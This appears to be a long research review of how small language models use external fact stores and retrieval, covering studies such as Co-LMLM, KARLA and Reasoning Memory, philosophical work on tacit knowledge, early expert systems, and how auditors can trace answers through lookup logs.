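Changing the instructions did not help. On 200 questions, the 3-billion-weight model scored 12.0 percent when the prompt told it to answer from the search results and 12.5 percent when the prompt let it ignore them. It scored 19.5 percent without passages. The fifth model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, answered only 200 simple questions and never received the chosen passages. Its score fell from 24.0 percent without passages to 17.5 percent with the best search results.

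Pandey also sorted 2,588 wrong answers that the models gave when they had the chosen passage. In 61 percent of the 7-billion-weight model's errors, the answer had nothing meaningful in common with the passage, and in another 24 percent the model declined to answer. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3-billion-weight model described it as "a large body of water". It also named Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*.

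### Why the scores came out so low

Exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because it contains extra words. When the 3-billion-weight model wrote that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889", the scoring program marked it wrong because the expected answer was "1889". A model that quotes a passage is probably more likely to answer in a full sentence than one answering from memory, so this rule may also have inflated the number of known answers that the models seemed to lose when given a passage. Counting such answers as correct would raise the 7-billion-weight model's score on unknown questions from 14.6 to about 21 percent.

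A passage can also contain the words of an answer without supporting it. A paragraph about Steven Spielberg's childhood contains his name but not the fact that he directed *Schindler's List*, so a model is right to decline to answer from it. This problem is worse in HotpotQA, because a single passage often lacks one of the facts the question requires. Pandey removed the 15 percent of chosen passages with the lowest scores and found almost no change, but this doesn't show how many of the remaining passages supported the answer.

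Sorting the questions into known and unknown by a first run can also make a useless change to the prompt seem to have a large effect. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right about half the time, depending on small details of the prompt. A first run would put about 50 of them in the known group and 50 in the unknown group. If the prompt then changed in any way, even by the addition of a useless paragraph, the model would get about 25 of the known ones wrong and about 25 of the unknown ones right. The paragraph would seem to have erased half of what the model knew and supplied half of what it lacked, although the model's total score was about 50 both times.

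Pandey did not repeat the first run with a reworded prompt and no passages, which would have shown how large this effect was. Adding the gains and losses together avoids the problem. By this measure, the chosen passages raised the scores of the three larger models by about 4 to 5 points, while the search results lowered them by 2 to 3 points. The search results were poor, partly because the store held so little of Wikipedia. The five best passages included one with the answer only 16 percent of the time.

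The models also date from 2024, and Pandey compressed all but Llama to 4 bits per weight. Llama ran at 16 bits and lost accuracy with search results too, so compression doesn't explain its loss.

The clearest reason to doubt the zero at 360 million weights is that Feldman and colleagues, who developed Co-LMLM, got a very different result with a SmolLM2 model of the same size. When they gave it four passages from a search of all of Wikipedia, its score rose from 25.4 to 52.2 on TriviaQA and from 1.4 to 17.9 on the difficult SimpleQA. For TriviaQA, they accepted an answer that appeared anywhere in the first 100 characters. Pandey's study is good evidence that an ordinary small model with a simple search program may do worse than the same model alone, but weak evidence of a limit set by size.

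### Reading a passage

Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025), in *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, measured reading separately from the rest of the task. They gave a model with 0.5 billion weights the passages that support the answer and made it answer immediately. Before any special training, it gave the exact answer to 38.6 percent of Natural Questions. Pandey's model from the same family, with three times as many weights, got about 13 percent of all its questions right with the chosen passage. The question sets differ, but the comparison suggests that better passages explain much of the gap.

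Kotoge and colleagues then trained the small model in two stages. It first learned to imitate successful searches by a teacher model with 3 billion weights. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Correct answers earned a reward, and wrong answers brought a penalty that grew as the model departed from the teacher's behavior. MuSiQue, in the table, is a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer.

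| Skill | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from the right passage, simple questions | 38.6 | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| Answering from the right passages, MuSiQue | 16.6 | 31.2 | 41.3 |
| Finding the answer with the first search, simple questions | 0.4 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Finding the answer with several searches, MuSiQue | 5.2 | 58.3 | 66.8 |
| Whole task, average of seven tests | 0.6 | 32.9 | 35.3 |

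Training almost closed the gap in reading a single passage, even though the teacher had six times as many weights. *KARLA*, in which Crespin and colleagues taught already-trained models to query a database, also found only a small gap between large and small models. As a comparison, they gave Qwen3 models the database's facts about the subject of each PopQA question. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 54.5, and one with 8 billion scored 58.7.

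Reading is even easier when the store returns a few words instead of a passage. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to PopQA questions and found 45 errors. Only one was a case where the model received the right entry but failed to use it.

A model must also follow the facts it retrieves when they conflict with those stored in its weights. Crespin and colleagues tested this by swapping facts between entities in their database, so that Paris might get London's population and area. A KARLA model with 4 billion weights followed the altered database 96.1 percent of the time. An ordinary model given the same altered facts in its context followed them 87.3 percent of the time, and only 77.8 percent of the time for the best-known quarter of the subjects, which its weights probably stored best. Training can thus teach a model to follow a database even when its weights still hold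 the original facts.

How well a model reads one relevant passage or entry therefore seems to depend much more on its training than on its size, at least above a few hundred million weights.

### Noticing that a lookup is needed

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that small models search less often than large ones, although they know less and so should search more. On HotpotQA, a model with 1.7 billion weights made 1.72 searches per question, while one with 32 billion made 3.02. When asked for the birth country of the director of *The Great Silence*, the small model wrote that it needed to search but didn't. It named the wrong director, Sergio Leone, then the right one, Sergio Corbucci, and wrote that Corbucci sounded Spanish, although he was born in Italy.

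Training the small model on the large model's successful searches raised its score only from 42.3 to 47.9. The large model often skips a search when it has stored the fact, so the small model learned from its examples to skip searches for facts it hadn't stored. Liu and colleagues then told the large model to act as if it had no knowledge of the world, and kept only the examples in which it looked everything up. The small model trained on these scored 57.6, close to an ordinary model with 8 billion weights (58.2) and not far below the 32-billion-weight model (60.3).

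They also tested whether the small model could learn to search only when necessary. They trained a separate program to estimate the model's confidence from its internal activity, and let the model answer from its weights on the 5 percent of queries where its confidence was highest. Its score fell by 4.8 or 9.0 points, depending on how they had trained it, while the large model's score fell by 0.3. At 10 percent of queries, the small model lost about 15 points and the large one 0.6. A question usually takes two or three queries, so one bad guess can make the final answer wrong even if the other lookups succeed.

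Whether a model skips the right lookups therefore depends on its size, or at least on how much knowledge it stores. A small model could avoid the problem by looking up every fact, though this would take more searches. This partly answers the sceptics' claim that a model needs stored knowledge to detect gaps in what it has stored, since a model that looks up every fact doesn't need to detect them.

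Such a rule is harder to apply to Co-LMLM, which starts lookups in the middle of its own sentences. In 12 of its 45 errors, it never made the lookup it needed. Asked who wrote the screenplay for the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before each answer, scores rose by up to 9.3 points. The version trained on web pages gained 2.7 points on PopQA's 1,399 questions, because forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

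### Asking for the right thing

The most common error in Co-LMLM was fetching the wrong entry, which accounted for 32 of the 45 errors. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model started a lookup in the right place but received the name of a cinematographer, then the description of a photography magazine. Some of these errors were unavoidable. For example, at least five books are titled *Rage*, and when the model was asked who wrote it, the store returned Bob Woodward but the test expected Jonathan Kellerman. Feldman and colleagues could not always tell whether the store contained the right fact.

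KARLA's models usually look up the right fact. Crespin and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, write about 37,000 paragraphs from facts in YAGO, a database of 109 million facts, with a lookup before each fact. They added each relation in the database, such as "population", to the models' vocabulary as a single new word, so a model could not invent a relation that was not in the database. In new paragraphs, models of all four sizes gave the right subject more than 99 percent of the time and the right relation 87 to 91 percent of the time.

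| Model size | Right subject and relation in a lookup | PopQA without lookups, before training | PopQA with lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 86.7% | 16.4 | 78.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 89.5% | 22.3 | 79.0 |
| 4 billion | 91.0% | 23.4 | 80.9 |
| 8 billion | 87.9% | 27.3 | 80.6 |

The number of training examples mattered far more than the number of weights. With 100 or fewer examples of each relation, the models almost never wrote a correct lookup, and with 1,000, all four sizes reached similar accuracy.

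The models get a lot of help in reaching these scores, however. A separate system matches each name to an entity in the database, and it includes a model with 1.7 billion weights, nearly three times the size of the smallest KARLA model. The database supplies a short description of each subject, and PopQA scores fall by 13 to 23 points without these descriptions. Crespin and colleagues also replaced the ambiguous names in PopQA with Wikipedia article titles, which removes difficulties like the one with *Rage*. Each of these questions needs only one lookup.

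Kotoge and colleagues' model wrote its own searches and learned to match its teacher, finding the answer to 68 percent of simple questions with its first query. It started at 0.4 percent, probably more because it could not follow the required format than because it could not think of a query. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found that shortening the instructions to a model with 0.8 billion weights multiplied its score by 6.6 before any training.

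On harder questions, large models still seem to write better search queries. Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that their 32-billion-weight model had answered correctly and gave the documents it had found to their 1.7-billion-weight model. The small model got 74.7 percent right, compared with 47.9 percent when it did its own searching. This is close to a decisive test, and it suggests that a small model's queries hold it back. The true gain is probably smaller, though, because the 47.9 percent matches the small model's score on an ordinary set of questions, while the 926 were all questions that the larger model could answer.

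Size may also affect which search tools a model uses. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) gives models several tools that they can combine, such as keyword matching and a step that reorders the results. An untrained model with 8 billion weights used these two tools much more often than one with 4 billion. Training can change this, since adding questions with several steps to the training data led models to use both tools almost every time, even on simple questions.

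### Combining what the lookups return

The gap between small and large models is widest on questions with several steps. When given all the right passages, Kotoge and colleagues' trained model answered 31.2 percent of MuSiQue's questions, compared with 41.3 percent for its teacher. When it searched for itself, it also found the answer less often than the teacher, though it used 2.6 searches per question and the teacher used 1.6.

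Jayadas and colleagues tried to teach the whole skill by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. They trained the 0.8-billion-weight model only on MuSiQue, then tested it on MuSiQue and six other sets of questions. Its average score rose from 9.2 to 35.2 percent in the best run, about the same as an older 3-billion-weight model that had also learned to search this way. The training cost about $120 to $140. They picked the best version from each run by its score on the test questions, so the reported scores are somewhat too high.

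Much of this gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. At the start, about 72 percent of its attempts ended without a usable answer, mostly because it ran out of space. In the best run, this fell to about 1 percent.

Giving partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one, instead of rewarding only exact answers, also raised the average score from 27.1 to about 30.6 percent at the same point in training. The model made five attempts at each question and learned from the differences between their rewards. When only exact answers earned a reward, all five attempts often earned nothing, so the model had no differences to learn from. This may explain why Kotoge and colleagues, who rewarded only exact answers, found reinforcement learning so unstable without a teacher, although their model was also smaller and older.

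The best run reached only 16.1 percent on MuSiQue, compared with 53.1 percent on TriviaQA. In the attempts that Jayadas and colleagues read, the most common remaining failure was that the model did not work out which person or thing connects one step to the next. For the question about *The Great Silence*, that would mean the model searches for the director but never settles on Corbucci. None of the rewards fixed this, but the researchers did not count how often it happened.

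Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that model size matters. Their small model matched an 8-billion-weight model on HotpotQA, but on FRAMES, a harder set of questions, it scored 25.2, against 30.2 for the 8-billion-weight model and 36.6 for a 32-billion-weight model. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires long searches, the scores were 10.0, 16.0 and 21.0. The two larger models had no extra training in searching. The small model also had unusual help from the 32-billion-weight model, which read every document for it and passed on a summary of one to three sentences. A small model working alone would have to find the relevant sentences itself, in a context that grows with each search.

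Nobody knows yet whether size sets a fixed limit, because nobody has trained a small model on multi-step questions at close to the scale of ordinary training. So far, training has brought small models much closer to large ones at reading retrieved text and asking for information than at combining facts. Weakness at combining facts matters most to the proposal, because a reasoning core is supposed to be good at reasoning.

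### When the store has no answer

When a model judges whether its sources are sufficient, it can err by answering without support or by refusing when the sources contain the answer. Pandey's 7-billion-weight model often seemed to refuse wrongly.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, trained models with 350 million and 1 billion weights to check their sources before answering. The model writes a short report on whether the sources cover the question fully, adequately, partly or not at all. If they don't cover it at all, the model refuses to answer. When it answers, it quotes the passages it relied on. The training used about 3.1 million examples, with questions that another model had written from real documents. The researchers made some of the questions harder, for example by hiding information.

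They report that both models beat all others with fewer than 4 billion weights on HotpotQA and a similar test, and came close to models with 7 and 8 billion. This is further evidence that training can make a very small model a competent reader. The results don't show how reliably the models refuse to answer, because every question in both tests has an answer.

KARLA's training teaches the opposite response. Crespin and colleagues replaced the result with a failure marker in a tenth of the training lookups, so that the model would learn to continue from its own weights. When they made every lookup fail, the 0.6-billion-weight model scored 17.7 on PopQA, about the same as before its training. Continuing from the weights is reasonable for a model that has kept its facts, but a core would have few, so most of what it wrote would be guesses.

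The model that Liu and colleagues trained to look everything up learned to search again when a search failed. When they replaced a tenth of the search results with failures, its score fell by about 2 points, while the scores of the untrained model and the one trained on the large model's ordinary searches fell by about 12. The untrained model tended to make up an answer after a failed search. False information in the summaries lowered scores more than failed searches did. The model trained to look everything up lost 4.8 points, the untrained model 15.3, and the one trained on ordinary searches 18.7. What a small model does after a failed search depends heavily on its training. Searching again only helps if the fact is in the store, and these tests included no questions where the model should have stopped and said the fact was missing.

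## Knowledge that is hard to put in a store

Searching again can't help a model if nobody was able to write the missing knowledge down as an entry. Even when someone has written it down, the model may not look for it at the right moment, or may need it so often that stopping for a lookup each time would be too slow. Which of these problems arises depends on the kind of knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Stating it | Finding it at the right moment | Using it fast enough |
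|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and names | the year of the Battle of Gettysburg | easy | easy | easy |
| Definitions | what a vector space is | easy | fairly easy | slow in a text full of unfamiliar terms |
| Common sense | people do not sign letters after their funerals | easy one at a time, endless in total | hard | hard |
| Word meaning and idiom | to "kick the can down the road" is to postpone a problem | mostly easy | hard | hard |
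| Procedures | how to convert a number from base 7 to base 10 | possible in part | fairly hard | depends on the number of steps |
| Taste and judgment | whether a prosecutor went too far | hard | hard | hard |
| Knowing what exists to be looked up | the law sets a time limit on a tenant's claim | easy | hard | easy |

Common sense is hard to look up because, as with Willingham's tuxedo story, a reader who lacks it doesn't notice that anything is missing. Results from Feldman and colleagues suggest that a store of facts does little to supply it. Their 360-million-weight Co-LMLM scored 29.4 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing would score 20. Adding web pages to its training text, while keeping the same store, raised the score to 48.3. Ordinary SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion weights scored 46.3, 57.8 and 66.2. The larger ones were also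 trained on more text, so size may not explain all of the difference, but a core that needs common sense may have to stay fairly large.

Idioms are hard to look up because nothing marks them. Every word in "kick the can down the road" has an ordinary meaning, so a model would have to check every phrase. At Co-LMLM's 2.2 milliseconds per query, one lookup for each word of a 500-word page would add 1.1 seconds, plus the time for 500 searches. Co-LMLM also looks things up only while it is writing, so it has to understand the user's question from its weights.

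The tenant in the last row could find the time limit within seconds, but only if they knew that such limits exist. A core could keep that general knowledge in its weights and leave the length of each limit to the store. This knowledge may take up relatively little space in the weights, since one general fact about time limits covers thousands of specific limits.

### Knowing that and knowing how

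The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes him as writing, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." A store can therefore supply a model with truths but cannot train it in procedures.

One of Ryle's arguments, adapted from Lewis Carroll, applies closely to lookups. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and adding more premises will not help. A model that had to look up how to apply each rule it looked up would have the same problem, so at least some ability to apply rules has to be in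 the weights.

Other philosophers think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. One of them, Ginet, replied to Ryle that people use facts without consulting them. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without first thinking that turning it opens the door. Facts in a model's weights seem to work this way, but a fact in a store does have to be consulted, so Ryle's argument is stronger against a store than against memory.

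Swimming is a harder case for Ryle's opponents. An instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too", and the beginner may still drown. The philosopher Pavese answers that knowing how to do a task means understanding it as something like a computer program, which breaks the task into steps the person can already carry out. If that is right, a store can hold a procedure for any reader who can already do each step. Most adults can follow instructions for changing a fuse, but a beginning swimmer can't follow the instruction "stay afloat".

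Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, went further and held that some skills can't be put into words at all. He could ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. His best-known statement of this idea is "we can know more than we can tell", which infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes from a later book. He argued that people rely on many details while attending to the whole, and that a detail loses its meaning once they focus on it. People recognize a friend's face this way, without being able to list the features they relied on.

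A language model may be able to learn some of this knowledge even though nobody has stated it. An editor may not be able to explain what makes a sentence clumsy, but the training text contains millions of sentences that editors have improved. Training could put the pattern these sentences share into the weights, but an annotator looking for entries to store would find no passage that states it.

### Experts who could not state their own rules

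In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to write down experts' skill as explicit rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one of these "expert systems", PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules, none of which appeared in a textbook. Under one rule, the program concludes that there is strong evidence of emphysema if the patient has at least a mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild problem with gas exchange, and two measures of lung volume well above the predicted values.

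PUFF had much the same structure as a reasoning core with a store. Feigenbaum's group took Mycin, an earlier program for infectious diseases, removed its medical rules and kept the general part that draws conclusions from rules. But Feigenbaum concluded that a program's ability comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and less from its method of inference, which would mean that a reasoning core's ability depends mainly on what is in its store.

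The rules came from a lung specialist, whom the builders questioned about 100 real cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised by gaps in the rules and by wrong diagnoses that the rules logically implied. Feigenbaum wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but that patient questioning about particular cases can uncover this knowledge. For PUFF, this took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 new cases, the program and the specialist agreed about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the group defined agreement.

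That success was in a narrow task, where the evidence was already a list of measurements and each possible conclusion had a name. The method ran into trouble elsewhere. The review *First generation expert systems* (1988) found that builders tended to rely too much on textbooks and on experts' accounts of how they solved problems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that the rules often left out the conditions under which they applied. For example, a rule that a specialist meant only for adults might not mention age. In chess, according to *Learning Linear Causal Models*, every serious computer project had human advisers, but no good program relied mainly on rules taken from them.

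Businesses mostly chose databases over systems that reasoned from experts' rules. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a short history on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, explains that tables of facts were far easier to build and maintain. Those tables closely resemble the stores that researchers now want to attach to small models.

### Where the Cornell models draw the line

Zhao and colleagues limited the 2025 model's store to facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value, because these are easy to extract and check but hard to store in a model's weights. For example, their instructions call for extracting a birth date, a nationality and a list of occupations from the opening sentence of an article on Beyoncé.

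The instructions asked for reusable relation names, but the 54.6 million entries for even these simple facts used 8.5 million different relations, an average of about six entries per relation. Zhao and colleagues considered storing questions and answers instead, but worried that the annotating model would invent facts.

The 2026 model, Co-LMLM, stores any short span of text that answers a standalone question. Feldman and colleagues reduced the risk of made-up facts by storing exact quotations from the original documents. This method produced about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with about 145 million from the same text for a rebuilt version of the 2025 method.

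Their instructions also list what to leave unmarked, and therefore what the model should learn in its weights:

- dictionary definitions of ordinary words, such as what a multi-tool is
- anything an educated adult knows, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun
- anything that follows from a category, such as that a silk fabric is soft
- what people in a role normally do, such as a firefighter putting out a fire
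- labels that mean something only inside one document, such as "formula 11"

Annotators should mark about as many facts as a well-edited encyclopedia article has links.

The common knowledge in this list includes both general facts, such as that firefighters put out fires, and facts about a single entity, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Under the 2025 paper's test of whether knowledge carries over to other contexts, the fact about Paris belongs in the store. The 2026 instructions leave it in the weights because nobody needs to look it up. That is a sensible way to save lookups, but it means Co-LMLM's weights hold famous facts by design.

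The treatment of definitions is also questionable. In a sample passage about vector spaces, the instructions mark only the name of a field, functional analysis, because the rest counts as common mathematical knowledge, though most people would have to look up what a vector space is. A model that has to reason with such definitions should probably keep them in its weights, but this uses up weights that the store was supposed to save.

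The annotators also sometimes marked things that were not facts worth storing. These mistakes made up nearly a third of the errors that Feldman and colleagues found in their check.

### One passage, two rules

The 2026 instructions also include a worked passage from a page titled "The Over Prosecution of Kurt Mix". According to the passage, the BP-operated oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 22, 2010, killing 11 men who worked on it. It describes Mix, a BP engineer, as a first responder on "Top Kill", a plan to stop the spill. The instructions mark nine spans in the passage. The right-hand column below shows the 2025 instructions applied to the same text.

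| Piece of knowledge | 2026 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The date of the explosion | store | weights, because the date comes before the rig's name |
| The place | store | store |
| The number of deaths | store | store, with a relation such as "death toll" |
| Mix's employer and profession | store | store, if the employer's name came after Mix's |
| The purpose of Top Kill | store | store, with a relation such as "objective" |
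| Explosions kill people nearby, and someone has to stop a leak | weights | weights |
| Whether the prosecution was excessive | neither rule covers it | neither rule covers it |

Word order explains the first row. The 2025 instructions allow a lookup only after both the entity and the relation have appeared, and this sentence opens with the date.

The 2026 version marks the date but breaks one of its own rules in doing so. It attaches the question "When did the Deepwater Horizon explosion occur?", although the explosion is the next thing to be looked up. At that point the model has seen only the page's title and the word "On". Training it to form this query therefore teaches it to associate Kurt Mix with the rig and stores that association in its weights.

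The date is also wrong. The rig exploded on April 20 and sank on April 22. A store built from this page would hold the error as a readable entry.

The last row is a judgment. A store could hold the charges, the verdict and the opinions of named lawyers, but a model that read them all would still have to weigh them, and nobody has a rule for doing so that would fit in an entry.

### Storing procedures

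The best evidence that a store can hold more than facts comes from storing procedures. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) built Reasoning Memory, a system that looks up ways of solving problems. They started with solutions to about 3.2 million problems, mostly in science, written by the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A model with 32 billion weights split each solution into about ten general questions, such as how to convert a number from any base to base 10. For each question, it wrote a procedure of about 200 words that left out the original calculations, producing 32 million entries.

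When a model starts on a new problem, the software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that leads it to phrase its difficulty as a search query. The software finds the stored questions closest to that query and adds one of the matching procedures as a hint. The model makes several attempts with different hints, and the software keeps the shorter attempts, on the theory that a model writes more when it is unsure.

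Wu and colleagues tested models with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights. These are their average scores when each model made 30 attempts and the software kept eight:

| Subject | Ordinary answers | 30 attempts, no hints | 30 attempts with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.2 | 67.7 | 74.1 |
| Science | 51.1 | 54.4 | 56.1 |
| Coding | 31.1 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| All six tests | 50.0 | 54.9 | 59.8 |

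The reported 19.5 percent gain is the rise from 50.0 to 59.8. Half came from making more attempts and keeping the shorter ones, and the other half came from the procedures.

Passages from a large general collection of ordinary documents lowered the 32-billion-weight model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 78.9 to 60.4. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each problem and write a short hint that didn't give away the answer. Hints about facts raised scores by 7.8 points on average, and hints about method raised them by 9.4. GPT-5.2 wrote these hints with access to each problem, so they were better than a store could usually supply.

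In one of the paper's successful examples, the model still had to find the key step itself. The problem asks for every base b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The model looked up how to convert between bases, which turns the two numbers into b + 7 and 9b + 7. The retrieved procedure did not include the next step, which is to rewrite 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56. This shows that b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49. The example fits Pavese's account, in which instructions help someone who can already carry out the steps and put them together.

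Procedures from one subject also helped in others. In tests with the 8-billion-weight model, a store made only from coding solutions worked better than one made only from mathematics solutions, even on mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that solving problems in both subjects involves general habits, such as breaking a problem into cases and checking the result.

These results may not carry over to small models, because the study included none with fewer than 7 billion weights. The search program itself has 8 billion, far more than the billion-weight core that Karpathy proposed. The search can also fail. One model filled its query with details from its own problem and got back irrelevant procedures. When Wu and colleagues tried a model that had probably trained on much of the same material, the hints helped slightly in mathematics, lowered its science score and made no difference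 in coding. That model may already have had the procedures in its weights, in which case a store of procedures is partly a substitute for training.

### Arithmetic

Part of arithmetic can be treated as a table of facts, part as a skill, and part as a job for a calculator. The single-digit addition and multiplication tables contain 200 facts of at most 6.4 bits each. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, they would fit in fewer than a thousand weights, so moving them to a store would save almost nothing. A table can't cover all of arithmetic, though. Listing the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers would take about 40 million entries and still leave out longer numbers.

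Apart from the tables, arithmetic is a procedure that is easy to write down but tedious to carry out. The Goodfire model that lost some of its narrowly used weights could still set up a sum but got the total wrong. A written method for addition might not have helped, since the model would still have had to carry out the steps with its damaged weights. Reasoning Memory's entries leave out calculations.

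A calculator does exact arithmetic better than either a store or the weights, but someone has to give it the right calculation. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, 834 students, two-thirds of a school's total, take music. The search returned a procedure for dividing decimals, which didn't help much. The model worked out on its own that it needed 834 × 3/2, then halved 834 and tripled the result to get 1,251. If it had multiplied by 2/3 instead, a calculator would have returned 556 with no sign of a problem. Catching that mistake takes the common sense that a school can't have fewer students than its music classes do.

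## What an auditor can learn from the store

An auditor is anyone who has to find out what a model knows or why it wrote something, such as a regulator, a hospital that uses the model, or a developer's own safety team. Proponents say that a store makes this job much easier. Feldman and colleagues describe theirs as "editable, human readable, auditable". They built it from facts marked in the training text, so each entry is ordinary text with a link to the document it came from. Software outside the model runs every search, so it can also log each lookup and its result. Zhao and colleagues concede that wrong entries and bad matches will cause errors, but argue that people can easily trace and check them.

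### Tracing one wrong answer

Co-LMLM's wrong answer about who directed *The Photo* shows how this works. The expected answer was Hossein Shahabi, but the model wrote "A.S.C., Philip Tannura", then described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine. It made five lookups along the way:

| Text the software inserted | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| Philip Tannura, A.S.C., | A.S.C., Philip Tannura |
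| American photographic magazine | American photographic magazine |
| Québec | Québec |
| monthly | once a month |
| June 1952 | June |

The wrong name matches text the software had just inserted, so an auditor can tell that the model copied it rather than made it up. The entry links to the document that mentions Tannura, where the auditor can check whether he had anything to do with the film. The model also opened the lookup in the right place, so the error came from the search. Feldman and colleagues think the model focused on the word "Photo" and fetched entries about photography.

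The auditor can then search the store for Shahabi. If an entry names him as the director, the model's search missed it and needs improving. If no entry does, either the annotators missed the fact, which calls for better annotation, or the training text never contained it, which calls for another document.

The other four lookups show a weakness of the 2026 store. "Québec" and "monthly" are readable, but they don't state a fact. The annotators marked the shortest piece of text that answered a question, so an entry often leaves out its subject. The magazine lookups may even have come from articles about several magazines, which the model combined into one that never existed. The auditor has to open the source documents to check.

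Entries in the 2025 store don't have this problem, because each one names an entity, a relation and a value. The 2026 store could get the same benefit if it kept the annotator's question beside each entry. Some of these questions would be misleading, since the question or paraphrase was faulty in about 9 percent of the annotations that Feldman and colleagues checked.

An entry itself can also be wrong, like the date of the Deepwater Horizon explosion on the page about Kurt Mix. If a model repeated that date, an auditor could use the log to find the entry, and the entry to find the page. The auditor could then correct the entry and check the others from the same page.

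An auditor can learn much less from an ordinary model. If Co-LMLM's ordinary twin named the wrong director, the auditor could rephrase the question to see whether the answer changed. Researchers could also estimate which training documents had influenced the answer, as Ruis and colleagues did, but that takes a lot of computation and only ranks likely influences, without showing where the name came from. A model with ordinary retrieval does leave a log of the passages it received, but its answer may still have come from its weights.

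A lookup log has a milder form of the same problem, because the model can fetch an entry and ignore it. This was rare among the Co-LMLM errors that Feldman and colleagues examined, and an auditor can test for it directly. If the software inserted a different name in the answer about *Smoke* and the model still wrote "Lisa Unger", the answer must have come from the weights. Crespin and colleagues ran this kind of test at scale by swapping facts in KARLA's database.

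### What the model knows without its store

An auditor who reads the store learns what the model can look up. To treat the store as a full list of what the model knows, the auditor would also have to be sure that the weights hold little else.

Feldman and colleagues tested this by disconnecting the store. Before a model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. They lowered the scores of the lookup markers by 100, which makes their probability practically zero, so the model had to write plain text from its weights alone. These are the results for the model with 360 million weights that trained on web pages and Wikipedia:

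| Test | With its store | Store disconnected | Ordinary twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 50.6 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| SimpleQA | 21.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| T-REx | 54.5 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| Biographies | 33.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 |

The drop between the first two columns shows that the model depends on its store. Feldman and colleagues conclude from it that the method "genuinely shifts factual knowledge from model weights to the external memory". But the drop can't show how much knowledge left the weights, because that also depends on how much the weights would have held after ordinary training, which the twin's scores show.

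On PopQA, the disconnected model scored 1.6 points below its twin, which is within the margin of error. By this measure, its residual knowledge was close to normal. On TriviaQA, its score was about half its twin's. That test has almost 18,000 questions, so chance can't explain the difference.

PopQA is a poor test of this because ordinary small models hardly differ on it. The twin with 135 million weights, trained on Wikipedia alone, scored 15.2, and a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 11 trillion tokens, scored 24.0. On TriviaQA, they scored 6.4 and 45.1. The PopQA questions in this test concern very obscure subjects, and some, such as those about film genres, allow a lucky guess. If the twin's 18.9 consists largely of guesses, it had few facts that lookup training could have kept out, and the similar scores mean little. SimpleQA is even less informative, since the twin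 got 13 of its 1,000 questions right and the disconnected model got five.

T-REx has the opposite problem, because its sentences contain clues to the answer. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model should complete "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" with "actor". A model that had never heard of Sahni might guess that. The disconnected model scored two-thirds as high as its twin on T-REx, but some of that score probably comes from guessing.

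The biography scores are the strangest, because the disconnected model did better than its twin. The two Wikipedia-trained models also beat their twins when disconnected from their stores, scoring 18.0 and 18.7 against 10.4 and 10.0. Lookup training is very unlikely to have put more facts into the weights. The disconnected models may have written vaguer claims, which are more often true.

TriviaQA is therefore the best of the five tests for this purpose, and its results suggest that lookup training kept about half of the usual knowledge out of the weights. Some of the rest is there by design, since the annotators left well-known facts unmarked and TriviaQA has many easy questions. Some leaked in, for example through the annotators' questions. An article on Arun Kumar Sharma states that he became an assistant lecturer in 1948 and, later in the text, a reader. The annotator's question for the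 first post was "What position did Arun Kumar Sharma hold before becoming a reader?", which reveals the second.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025. Without its database, their largest model scored 12.8 on biographies, against 14.0 for its twin, and 38.5 on T-REx, against 52.0. They add that researchers lack good tests for knowledge that remains in the weights.

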